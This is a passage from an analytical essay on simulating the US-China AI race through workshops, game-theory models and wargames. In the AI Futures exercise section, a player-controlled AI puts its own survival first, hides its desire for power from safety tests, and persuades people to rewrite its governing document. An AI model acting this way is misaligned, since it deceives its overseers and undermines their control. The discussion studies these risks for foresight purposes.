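The national champion problem could also arise in Washington, because an administration that owned part of a lab would lose money by restricting it. Zhou Li (周力, 2026) writes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese commentary on AI and world order, that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5% of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government.

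A fairer comparison would run both scenarios in both places. If Americans brought up first-mover advantage during the FlowGPT crisis and Europeans did not, the difference would more likely come from their positions than from the scenario. If Americans and Europeans both brought it up only in Two Moonshots, the scenario would be the more likely explanation. Each combination of scenario and place would need several groups, because one persuasive player can change a two-hour discussion.

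RAND has already run an American scenario about misuse that would match FlowGPT better than Two Moonshots does. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that somebody releases by accident. The match is still imperfect, because the weapon is biological and the players' government has not sponsored the model.

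### Ottawa and countries further behind

Canada has no developer at the front of the race. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

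*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, sets out five scenarios for 2030. It draws on a scenario workshop rather than a role-played crisis. The organisers started with three variables: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are in the lead. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI far more capable than people.

| Scenario | What exists in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
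|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Roughly today's AI, but easier to control | Misuse | Encourage adoption, strengthen cyberdefences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced AI, short of AGI | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable ASIs | AI-enabled war | International cooperation to reduce conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable ASI | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that ASI serves humanity |
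| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable ASIs | Human extinction or loss of power | International cooperation to prevent it |

Many players in Two Moonshots treated an American AGI as something to support. The Hyperpower scenario shows the view from Canada, which would be living next door to the most likely hyperpower. In that scenario, a single controllable superintelligence carries a risk of tyranny, and the recommendations call for safeguards against control by any one country, including an ally.

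The response in all three superintelligence scenarios is international cooperation. This may be good advice for everybody, but a country without a leading developer also has few other options, since it can't outrun the leaders or slow them down by pausing its own work. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that if the leading powers refuse to cooperate, other governments should prepare agreements for them to join later. A map drawn in Washington could easily omit this branch, because no US action starts it.

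The workshop is weaker evidence about what Canadians would think of without prompting. The organisers chose five scenarios to illustrate risks they considered neglected, and sent them to participants beforehand in a background paper. Five speeds of progress, two levels of control and three arrangements of developers alone would make 30 combinations, so another team could have picked a different five.

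Governments still further behind have other worries. In The Paper's (澎湃新闻) *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, described a recent discussion with representatives of developing countries. He said some African countries are still building electricity supplies and internet connections, yet feel forced to keep up with AI. Many fear a new technological dependence. For them, the main difference between an American and a Chinese victory might be whose systems they would have to rent.

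### Beijing

On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by comparing AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day. He said AI should run fast and steadily, and remain safe, reliable and controllable. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and said China would help bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries, according to Xinhua's (新华社) *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026).

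Two readers of this speech could map the race very differently. Xinhua, China's state news agency, presented it as being about balancing development with safety and sharing the benefits. *Red Kraken*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets it as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. The passages Xinhua quotes don't state that aim. But a state that wanted to lead the world in AI would be unlikely to call its goal domination, and training thousands of foreign specialists is one way to gain influence.

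A longer account of China's position appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that people don't expect and might even threaten human survival.

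Much of the essay is about other dangers. One is inequality, for which Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Another is that "certain countries" repeatedly impose export controls and make rules in small clubs outside the United Nations. The essay does not name the United States, but few readers would doubt that it is one of the countries meant.

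American officials usually discuss export controls as a way to preserve a lead. In Qing Yuan's account, the controls destroy trust between the great powers, which makes it harder to cooperate on military AI or assess risks together. A merged map should therefore include a link from "the US tightens export controls" to "safety talks fail", which an American mapmaker might leave out. But Beijing has an interest in drawing that link, because it wants the controls to end.

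The essay proposes gradual remedies. It recommends that governments set red lines, keep AI under human control and leave each country free to choose how it regulates. They should build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and work through the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which opened in Shanghai in 2026. The essay also recommends giving industry room to experiment, and it does not call for a slowdown.

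It is unclear how far the essay speaks for the leadership. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The translation can also be disputed, because some Chinese readers understand the term translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. But there are other signs of official concern. Miailhe says that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, names loss of control as a risk.

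### Is China racing towards AGI?

Those who think so can cite statements by Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used this to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

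Others think China mainly wants to put AI to wide use. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, concluded in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. Rendall and colleagues take a similar view.

China's practice of giving models away fits this second view. Zhou reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking in July 2026, is free for anyone to download and run. So are leading models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, and using them costs a fraction of the price of closed American models. A country that hoped to dominate the world by being the only owner of AGI would have little reason to release its best models. But openness is also an obvious strategy for a country that is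 behind, and a Chinese lab that took the lead might stop releasing its models.

Some of the disagreement disappears if we treat China as several actors. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues on a meeting about great-power coordination, criticised the American habit of treating China as one closed entity with a single AI drive. A company can pursue AGI while the Party mostly wants better factories and hospitals. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, which would make them less worried about losing control than a lab that expects both.

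The distinction between using AI widely and racing to build AGI may matter less if events move quickly. The chips, electricity and engineers that a country gathers to use AI widely are also useful for building AGI, and Beijing could redirect them if an American company announced that it had succeeded. The merged map should therefore include a branch in which China starts to race because it believes someone else is about to win. In Two Moonshots, the Chinese programme instead comes before the American claim.

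### Does the word "race" take sides?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this concern in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking as if there were one. Such talk can make caution look like surrender and convince a rival to hurry. If Beijing mostly wants wide use of AI, then describing both countries as racing to AGI also attributes an American goal to China, a case of mirror imaging.

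Calling AI development a race can also suit the people who do it. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's Mark Zuckerberg on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to say this whether or not it's true. Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors wrote in 2026 about technology companies as power brokers in the US-China "AI race".

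An invented example shows how talk could start a race that neither side wants. Suppose each state scores 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. A state that races alone scores 3, and one that pauses alone scores 0. Let *p* be the probability that a state gives to its rival pausing. Pausing is worth 4*p*, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. So the state pauses only if

*p* > 2/3

If each government puts *p* at 0.7, both pause and score 4. If a few speeches about winning the race then lower *p* to 0.6, both race and score 2, even though their aims and technology haven't changed.

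The argument fails in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, where racing alone scores more than mutual restraint and a change in *p* makes no difference. The danger of race talk therefore depends on whether governments would prefer a joint pause to winning alone.

Another reply is that Americans did not invent the competition. Zhou describes an escalating model race, a narrowing gap between the United States and China, and electricity supply as a new battleground. These are Chinese descriptions of a contest, though one over models, markets and power stations rather than over who builds AGI first. A government that refused to discuss a Chinese sprint to AGI would also be badly prepared if one began.

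Other ways of talking about AI aren't neutral either. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, points out that American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on trustworthy AI suits its experience as a regulator. The centre applies the same reasoning to China, whose description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance.

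A mapmaker can deal with this by writing "believes it is in a race" on an actor's sheet, with the reasons, instead of assuming from the start that every actor is racing. The map can then include a branch in which that belief changes. Duettmann and colleagues suggested studying whether governments could turn a race for capabilities into a race for security, predictability and control.

### When would a state choose to pause?

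*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues for a moratorium on superintelligence from self-interest rather than the good of humanity, which supporters often appeal to. Its model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has an 85% chance of keeping its superintelligence under control. Pausing slows a state down, but if it still wins, it is completely safe.

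The states' choices depend on four variables. Δ is the frontrunner's lead. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely. *C* is the harm both states suffer if control is lost, and it can exceed 1 because the harm of extinction would outweigh the benefit of any victory. σ is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, and by whom.

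The model has four possible outcomes, which the paper calls worlds. In Preemption, both states race because they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe. This outcome is most likely when they are level. In Trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In Safe Harmony, both pause because a catastrophe would be so damaging.

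A simplified version with two equal states shows where the boundaries come from. Suppose the winner scores 1, the loser scores 0 and a catastrophe scores −*C*. Suppose also that a racing state always beats a pausing one unless there is a catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5. A state that breaks the pause has an 85% chance of winning and a 15% chance of catastrophe, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Keeping the pause is better if *C* is above about 2.33.

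| Two equal states | Neither breaks a joint pause if *C* is above | Pausing pays even against a racing rival if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets 0, racing state always wins | 2.33 | Never |
| Loser gets 0.3, racing state always wins | 1.33 | Never |
| Loser gets 0, pausing state still wins 20% of the time | 1.5 | 7.5 |

In the top two rows, a state that expects its rival to race should race too, however terrible a catastrophe would be. Pausing alone would forfeit its chance of winning and leave the risk at 15%. In the bottom row, pausing alone cuts the risk to 12%, because the careful state might still win, so pausing is worthwhile if *C* is large enough.

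This helps explain the split among the Two Moonshots players. Those who feared AI more than China were acting as if *C* was high, and those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage were acting as if *W* was high. The two groups could have recommended opposite policies even if they agreed on every fact in the briefing.

The 15% risk is one of the model's weaker assumptions. It comes from surveys of AI researchers that asked about different kinds of bad outcome, and the paper notes the uncertainty. The model also assumes, as Armstrong and colleagues' does, that both players agree on how risky racing is, but real governments might not. It leaves out companies and other countries, and although a state can choose to pause, the model does not account for how its rival would check that it had.

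The paper argues that governments' perception of *C* is rising, and cites open letters and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. An American poll can't show how the Chinese leadership sees the danger. The *Qiushi* essay, published six months later, is better evidence, but its author wants red lines and cooperation on easy subjects rather than a halt.

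The argument also has fewer independent supporters than it might seem. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper and the two others in which he and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing. Two of his co-authors on this paper work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. These connections don't affect the algebra, but they may have influenced the choice of variables and the 15% figure, which are matters of judgement.

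CNAS gives a reason to think *W* is lower than many people in Washington assume. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence, and sometimes this might be too expensive or not work. CNAS considers five ways AGI could change the balance of power, including faster economic growth and new weapons. Another of the five is a large-scale loss of control, which could wipe out the leader's gains.

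CNAS also divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. Governments might not know which phase they are in, because AGI could arrive gradually or out of sight.

Some cooperation has begun. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though jacquesthibs notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. CNAS wants American officials to keep talking to China about AGI. It also wants them to deny China American technology, prepare to steal AGI if China builds it first, and run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. A planner in Beijing who read that list would have good reason to add an American attack to the map.

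## What appears when the actors are played against each other?

A merged map can include both an American attack and China's preparations for one, but each branch comes from someone thinking alone. In a role-played race, the players representing Washington, Beijing and the AI companies have to deal with one another. Each move changes what the others want to do next, so a game can end in a way no player intended. There was little of this interaction in RAND's exercises because all the players were on the same side.

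In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) argue that such interactions are too complicated for one expert to think through. They also think conflict makes players more inventive. Their work grew out of a role play that Avin and two Oxford researchers first tried in July 2017, two months after the Prague workshop. In the early games, players could choose almost any role and attempt almost anything.

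The designers asked players to be realistic but not too conservative. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. A group that always chose the most likely action would keep producing the same story. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, an AGI that might or might not be safe, and China about to found a small city on Mars.

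### How Intelligence Rising works

Free-form games differ so much that patterns are hard to find, so in 2019 the designers turned theirs into Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise with fixed teams and rules. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, it has since evolved into five versions, including an educational board game. A full game takes four to five hours, and Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*) that attempts to make it much shorter had failed.

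The usual version has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams first negotiate, together or in private. Each team then chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its players can describe, such as blockading Taiwan, bribing a rival's researchers or offering visas to engineers. The limit forces players to prioritize, since a government that uses both actions to win an election has none left for AI that turn.

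Each team also divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, where advanced systems depend on earlier ones. The tree has two lanes, one for AI that understands language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in complex environments. Some projects make AI more capable and others make it safer.

Each team commits to its choices before seeing anyone else's. Teams can also keep a policy action or research project secret from everyone but the facilitator. The facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for budget, soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power. New AI products cause problems such as disinformation, which lower global stability unless somebody deals with them. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and can drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

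The race ends with what the designers call radically transformative AI, a technology that changes life as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be an AGI, defined in the game as an agent that pursues goals, or a broad set of AI services. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe, and safety research done beforehand improves the odds. Teams can also win by building up enough power of other kinds, and everybody can lose together.

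### A treaty that collapsed in ten minutes

One online game had two players for the United States and one each for China, Alphabet and Tencent, with Gruetzemacher as facilitator. The US players spent about six years of game time negotiating a treaty. Under its terms, the United States would stop Alphabet from making AI more capable, China would do the same with Tencent, and everyone would publish their safety research.

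China's player had from the start been using secret actions to build up cyber power. When the Americans asked for a quick redraft of the treaty, the player left out a clause that would have banned China from hacking, and the Americans signed without noticing.

China's lead in cyber power then grew so large that it was about to win the game. To prevent this, the Americans privately told Alphabet that they would ignore any research it did on autonomous cyberweapons, which the treaty forbade. Alphabet's player saw an opportunity to build AGI instead, reasoning that Alphabet had done the most safety research and was therefore the best team to build it. Felstead warned that real labs might all reason this way. Alphabet's player wanted to keep the project secret but did not understand how secret actions worked, so everybody saw it.

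The Americans had already used both their actions for that turn. They had about two minutes to react, and one of them realised too late that they could have tried to stop Alphabet by force. China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. The US government later retaliated with nuclear weapons, and Alphabet's hurried attempt at AGI failed on a dice roll. China's cyber power left it leading a global coalition. China spent years testing its own AI system, which turned out to be safe, and used the system to establish communist rule worldwide.

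None of the players had set out to start a nuclear war. The Americans' map might have included a small, secret exception to the treaty, and Alphabet's might have included a chance to build AGI. The war resulted from both choices together, when China had a large lead in cyber power and the United States had just elected a populist president.

The collapse also depended on accidents. Alphabet's player had misunderstood a rule, and China's player had asked for that role partly to teach people in AI safety to be wary of cooperating with ruthless opponents. A mapmaker can still take a useful branch from the game, in which a government secretly permits one breach of a treaty and gets a much more dangerous one, but cannot tell from a single game how often treaties would fail.

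### What recurred in 43 games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, looked for patterns in 43 games that three of them facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Late in a game, one bloc often led in research while the other led in cyber power, so a single theft could erase a lead a company had built over the whole game.

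In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system. Late conflicts ranged from hacking to nuclear war, which broke out in a few games. The leader's safety work did not prevent these attacks, because the losing state feared both an AI that nobody could control and domination by a rival. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that rival states need to agree beforehand that whoever wins will respect the others' independence.

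The earlier example of the rival state shows why this might work. The state attacked because its expected loss of 30 was more than the 20 it would lose by attacking. If a promise of independence halved the expected loss to 15, an attack would no longer be worthwhile. But the state has to believe the promise, and a winner with overwhelming power could easily break it. The facilitators think a credible promise would require the rivals to give each other unprecedented access to their most sensitive technology.

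Several teams often finished on the same turn. Each team then rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to make the ending bad. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 64% with two systems and about 51% with three. In a two-team finish, a team that considers only its own system sees a 20% risk, when the world faces 36%.

This calculation treats the failures as independent, which they might not be. If one team had stolen the other's model, both copies could have the same flaw and fail together, and the risk would stay closer to 20%. A map should therefore show whether two AGIs came from separate projects or from one stolen model.

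Players often broke public promises in secret. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the final system jointly. In those games the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity did not. An agreement can fail this way even when each team is likely to comply. If each of four teams independently had an 80% chance of keeping its word, all four would do so only 41% of the time.

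Teams also formed blocs along national lines. Players for China and Tencent spent most of their turns planning together, although nobody had told them to. American companies usually sided with the US government too, but they often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation, and were more likely to act without the government's knowledge.

Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it as the race neared its end. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team with a finished system the choice to wait, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed deployment because of immediate safety concerns. In the online game, China tested for years, but by then it had beaten its rivals and had very little to lose by waiting.

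Some games included a pause before anyone had built the final system, and these games often ended better. Such a pause may be easier to agree on because no team has a finished product to give up.

### How far can these patterns be trusted?

The results come mainly from the memories of three people who helped design the game, ran it and then wrote the paper. Each facilitator first listed answers separately, using their own notes as reminders. The three then grouped the answers in a discussion led by Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games. This was a sensible precaution, but the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, so their lists were not independent.

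Only 17 of the 43 games have completed written forms. Suppose those forms recorded an attack by the losing side in eight games. The true share could then be anywhere from 19% (8 of 43), if none of the other 26 games had such an attack, to 79% (34 of 43), if all of them did. The paper mostly uses words such as "often" and "quite a few", so readers cannot tell where in such a range a pattern lies. Dramatic endings may also seem more common than they were, because they are easier to remember than quiet ones.

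Some of the patterns came from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems for governments unless the governments acted early. It is unsurprising, then, that governments usually lagged behind, although their players could have acted early and mostly didn't.

| Pattern | What the rules contributed | What the players contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Governments react late | New AI causes problems unless a government acts early | Most government teams dealt with current problems instead of preparing for later ones |
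| China takes over its companies more easily | An American takeover has to pass extra checks | Chinese teams chose to work together |
| US policy is unstable | An election every two turns, settled partly by dice | New presidents abandoned earlier agreements |
| Treaties break down | Teams can act in secret | Teams chose to cheat |
| Nobody delays deployment | Teams have victory conditions to pursue | Teams turned down an explicit offer to wait |

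We can learn more about people from the last two rows than from the first three, because the rules allowed teams to keep treaties or wait. But the players also knew they were in a game. One of the American players in the online game suspected that avoiding disaster mattered more than who won, yet felt obliged to keep competing so that the game would be fun. That player wanted a version that everyone could win together.

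Most of the players were more interested in AI than the general public is. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. None of their teams delayed deployment, which is more striking because one might expect such people to be unusually careful. They may also have expected a race and an attack because they had read about both.

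None of the listed venues was in China. Twenty-one games took place in the UK, seven in the United States, seven in other countries and eight entirely online. Players were mostly American or European, and many were less comfortable playing China than a Western actor. Even American players found it hard to switch between a Democratic and a Republican president.

This weakens one of the study's more unusual findings, that China generally reduced extreme risks more consistently than the United States. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided Western states kept their independence. Real Chinese leaders might be as careful as these players, but Western players who care about AI safety may have given China their own priorities, which would be mirror imaging even though it made the rival look better.

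The game's pace of AI progress has proved more accurate. The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to surprise players, but by 2024 they found that the game's pace had been closer to what happened than their own estimates.

### Do actors without an AI lab matter?

In the early free-form games, the designers tried many roles besides governments and AI companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that teams with neither advanced AI research nor the authority to regulate it had few useful actions and seldom changed the outcome much. They give this as one reason four teams can tell a plausible story about a global race.

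If this is right, a roadmap with 18 actors may take a lot of effort for little benefit. A few companies control most of the computing power, and only a few governments can regulate them directly. Having fewer actors also gives players more time to negotiate.

But a role can look powerless because of how a game works. Intelligence Rising gives every team a research capacity and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. An investor who withdraws a loan, or a judge who blocks a merger, has a strong effect through money or law, but that effect changes the story only if the facilitator thinks of it. The finding also comes from early experiments, which the paper describes in a footnote without saying how many games were played or which teams took part.

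The game's players included Alphabet and Microsoft but not the smaller start-ups that made many of the best AI products. The designers acknowledge that they treated such companies only as outside shocks. Axios later described games with teams for OpenAI and DeepSeek, so the designers seem to have corrected this. A group planning in 2020 would have needed to include a company like OpenAI as a player before its importance was obvious.

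Events in 2026 also suggest that actors without a lab can matter. The subscribers' lawsuit and the lab employees' joint statement have not stopped the race, but the lawsuit has changed what companies can safely say to one another, and the statement has changed what their staff will accept.

Adding an actor can also make a map more complete without changing who wins. The free-form games, which had a wider range of roles, touched on religion, health, the environment and new social movements. A government might want to know how a race would affect hospitals even if hospitals had no effect on the race. For that purpose, adding a hospital manager to the game could be more useful than adding another AI company.

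Players can also reject a plausible story. The facilitators found that many players resisted a future in which one company becomes rich enough to control everyone else, although the East India Company is some precedent for it. Playing an actor does not guarantee that people will imagine everything the actor could do.

### The AI system as a player

In Intelligence Rising, the final AI is mainly something a team builds and then rolls dice for. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives the AI its own player in its exercise. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run the exercise more than 30 times. It takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

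The exercise starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any person, and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose this date because they consider it the last point in the story that is close to a robust prediction. They expect governments to consider extreme measures after that.

At this starting point, China has already stolen the model, so players cannot find out whether better security would have prevented the theft. Most runs then reach superintelligence. Cyberattacks have occurred in all of them, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a world war in a few. The AI has followed human intentions in some games and pursued different aims in others.

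Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a game with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another played the chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and the AI became more capable in every round.

Adler first rolled dice to find out what the AI valued. The result was an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. The dice represent the designers' view that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values its makers intend. They also prevent the player from making every AI a villain or a friend.

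The other players then have to deal with an actor whose aims they cannot see. In a separate run, the AI wanted power but kept to some ethical limits. The American labs' safety tests did not reveal its desire for power, because they mostly looked for outrageous behaviour that this AI would have avoided. The AI exploited conflicts between people. Once it was good enough at persuasion, everyone important needed an AI adviser, and people under its influence could rewrite the document that set out how the AI should behave.

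That last step is a useful branch for a merged map. A company might build an AI that obeys its written instructions perfectly and still lose control, if the AI persuades the people who write them. A map that treats the AI only as a safe or unsafe product could not show this possibility.

The game also raised the question of how many AI actors there are. Copies of one model can have different instructions and so pursue different goals, and the AI player had some of them clash. During a power struggle inside an American lab, it mattered who controlled the computers and wrote those instructions. In principle the game contained thousands or even millions of AI factions, but the largest five controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power and money. A mapmaker could reasonably give each of those five a separate sheet and group the rest together.

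Adler points out that a person playing the AI cannot plan like a superintelligence. The player may therefore miss the AI's best moves. The game can also make the AI too powerful, since people have to decide how persuasive it is without being able to test a future system. Failures that a human player can think of still belong on the map, but the share of games the AI wins is weak evidence about the real danger.

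### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

Two runs of the AI Futures exercise had opposite endings. In one, the US government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the designers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

The set-up was similar to the plan in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course rather than predicting it.

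In the other run, China was the worried and competent government. It wanted to avoid both human extinction and American dominance. The United States and the labs behaved more or less as the players expected the real ones to. Even economic partners such as Brazil would not support China's proposal because they were afraid to oppose Washington, and the AIs won easily.

A simple bargaining model can explain the difference. Suppose the benefits of a good future are worth 1 in total and a catastrophe is worth 0. If there is no deal, the United States wins the race unless AI destroys everyone, and China gets nothing. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe as Washington sees it. Racing is then worth 1 − *r* to the United States. Now suppose a deal would remove the danger and give the United States a share *x* of the benefits. Washington accepts only if

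*x* > 1 − *r*

while China accepts anything that leaves it more than nothing. If Washington puts *r* at 0.3, any American share between 70% and 100% suits both sides. If Washington sees no danger, *r* is 0 and it would want more than everything, so no deal is possible.

In this model, whether there is a deal depends on how much the leading country fears a catastrophe. China's own estimate of the danger does not appear in the condition for a deal. China gets nothing from either an American victory or a catastrophe, so becoming more worried gives it nothing more to offer.

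China could improve its position by making the race less attractive to the United States. If China could credibly threaten to halve the United States' chance of winning, the United States would accept a deal giving it any share above 50%, even if it saw no danger from AI. Such a threat could also start a war. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively and pushed harder for a deal early on.

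Missile strikes did destroy data centres in this game, so Taiwan's new chips made up a much larger share of the world's remaining computing power. For example, if the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan makes 4 a month, a month's production adds 4%. If strikes leave only 20 units, the same production adds 20%. An attack meant to slow the race could therefore give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

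The comparison is weak evidence that only Washington can secure a pause. If the humans had a 50% chance of winning regardless of which government was cautious, two games would produce this pair of results a quarter of the time. The players' skill and the AI's goals could also have affected the results.

China also had very little time, because the second game began about nine months before superintelligence, when the American lead was already large. With a start several years earlier, China might have gained more computing power or found allies who were less dependent on the United States. A fairer test would repeat both set-ups from an earlier date, with the same AI goals and several different groups of players. But each game requires a room of people for half a day, which is one reason people are interested in having language models play the parts.

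### Animal advocates in an AI race

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw for a wargame adapted from the AI Futures exercise. They wanted to know whether their plans for helping animals would still work if AI advanced quickly. Between them, they played governments, AI labs, meat companies, makers of alternative proteins, animal charities, funders and the media.

The game had four rounds over three hours, and its scenario began in January 2029. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI-run system for farming caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American labs had built AGI.

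The advocates started with familiar methods, running huge campaigns against Golden Wing in several African regions, but the chicken was cheap and easy to buy, and consumers hardly responded. The US government banned cultivated meat (meat grown from cells) in the first round, which stopped its development there. Some charities later lost their tax-exempt status. As war became more likely, governments cared more about a reliable food supply than about animal welfare.

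One plan worked briefly. Vegan employees at a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and won. Once AGI could do their work, the company no longer needed them, and the US government ordered their dismissal.

That result matters for other maps of the race, such as the earlier example of a three-month pause, where the safety team's options included resigning. A threat to stop work depends on the company needing the workers, so it weakens as AI takes over more research, perhaps just when employees are most worried. Employees who want binding safety rules would therefore do better to demand them early, while the company still needs their work. They could still go public later, because a former employee can embarrass the company even after it has stopped needing their work.

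AI safety groups could have found this branch without considering animal welfare. The animal advocates found it because their plan relied on sympathetic staff inside an AI company, and the other players let them see that plan fail.

The advocates had little effect on the race, which moved towards war between the United States and China. This fits the finding that teams without AI research or regulatory power seldom change the outcome. But the game was useful to them because they wanted to know how the race would affect their own work. Several participants concluded that campaigns lasting many years might not have time to succeed.

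The organisers called their starting scenario an amateur forecast and did not present the ending as a prediction. They had given China the farming system and announced AGI on a schedule, so the game could not test whether either would happen. The advocates arrived without a prepared strategy, which might explain some of their failures. The organisers said next time they would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race.

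## Do more viewpoints produce better foresight?

The Prague group claims that extra viewpoints improve a map's coverage, which doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. A team could list 40 ways for the race to end, include the right one, and still judge a wrong one most likely. Readers can easily mistake coverage for accuracy because a map drawn from five positions looks better informed than a map drawn from one.

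The two claims need different evidence. To test coverage, researchers would give many teams the same question and the same amount of time, have half the teams work from separate viewpoints, and count how many of the relevant scenarios each team found. This requires a complete list of those scenarios, which nobody has for an AI race, although capture-recapture can give a rough minimum for how many scenarios it would contain. To test accuracy, researchers need events with known outcomes, forecasters who haven't heard those outcomes, and a figure for how often a guess would be right.

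Researchers have tried both kinds of test on other subjects, such as labour disputes and software documents. People who write scenarios seldom check their accuracy, partly because they aren't trying to predict anything. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers and found five main uses for scenarios, such as anticipating threats and learning what people want from a technology, but forecasting was not among them.

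### Forecasting real conflicts

A mapmaker who works out a rival state's choices alone, by imagining being in its place, is role thinking. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, tested whether this predicts what people decide. (This is J. Scott Armstrong, who studies forecasting, and not the Armstrong who modelled the AI race.)

In a study published in 2011, researchers asked participants to predict the decisions made in nine real conflicts by considering how the people involved would see the situation. Other participants took the roles and dealt with one another, a method called simulated interaction, and the researchers used each group's decision as its forecast. Green (2004) had already compared role players with game theorists and with students who used unaided judgement, meaning no particular method.

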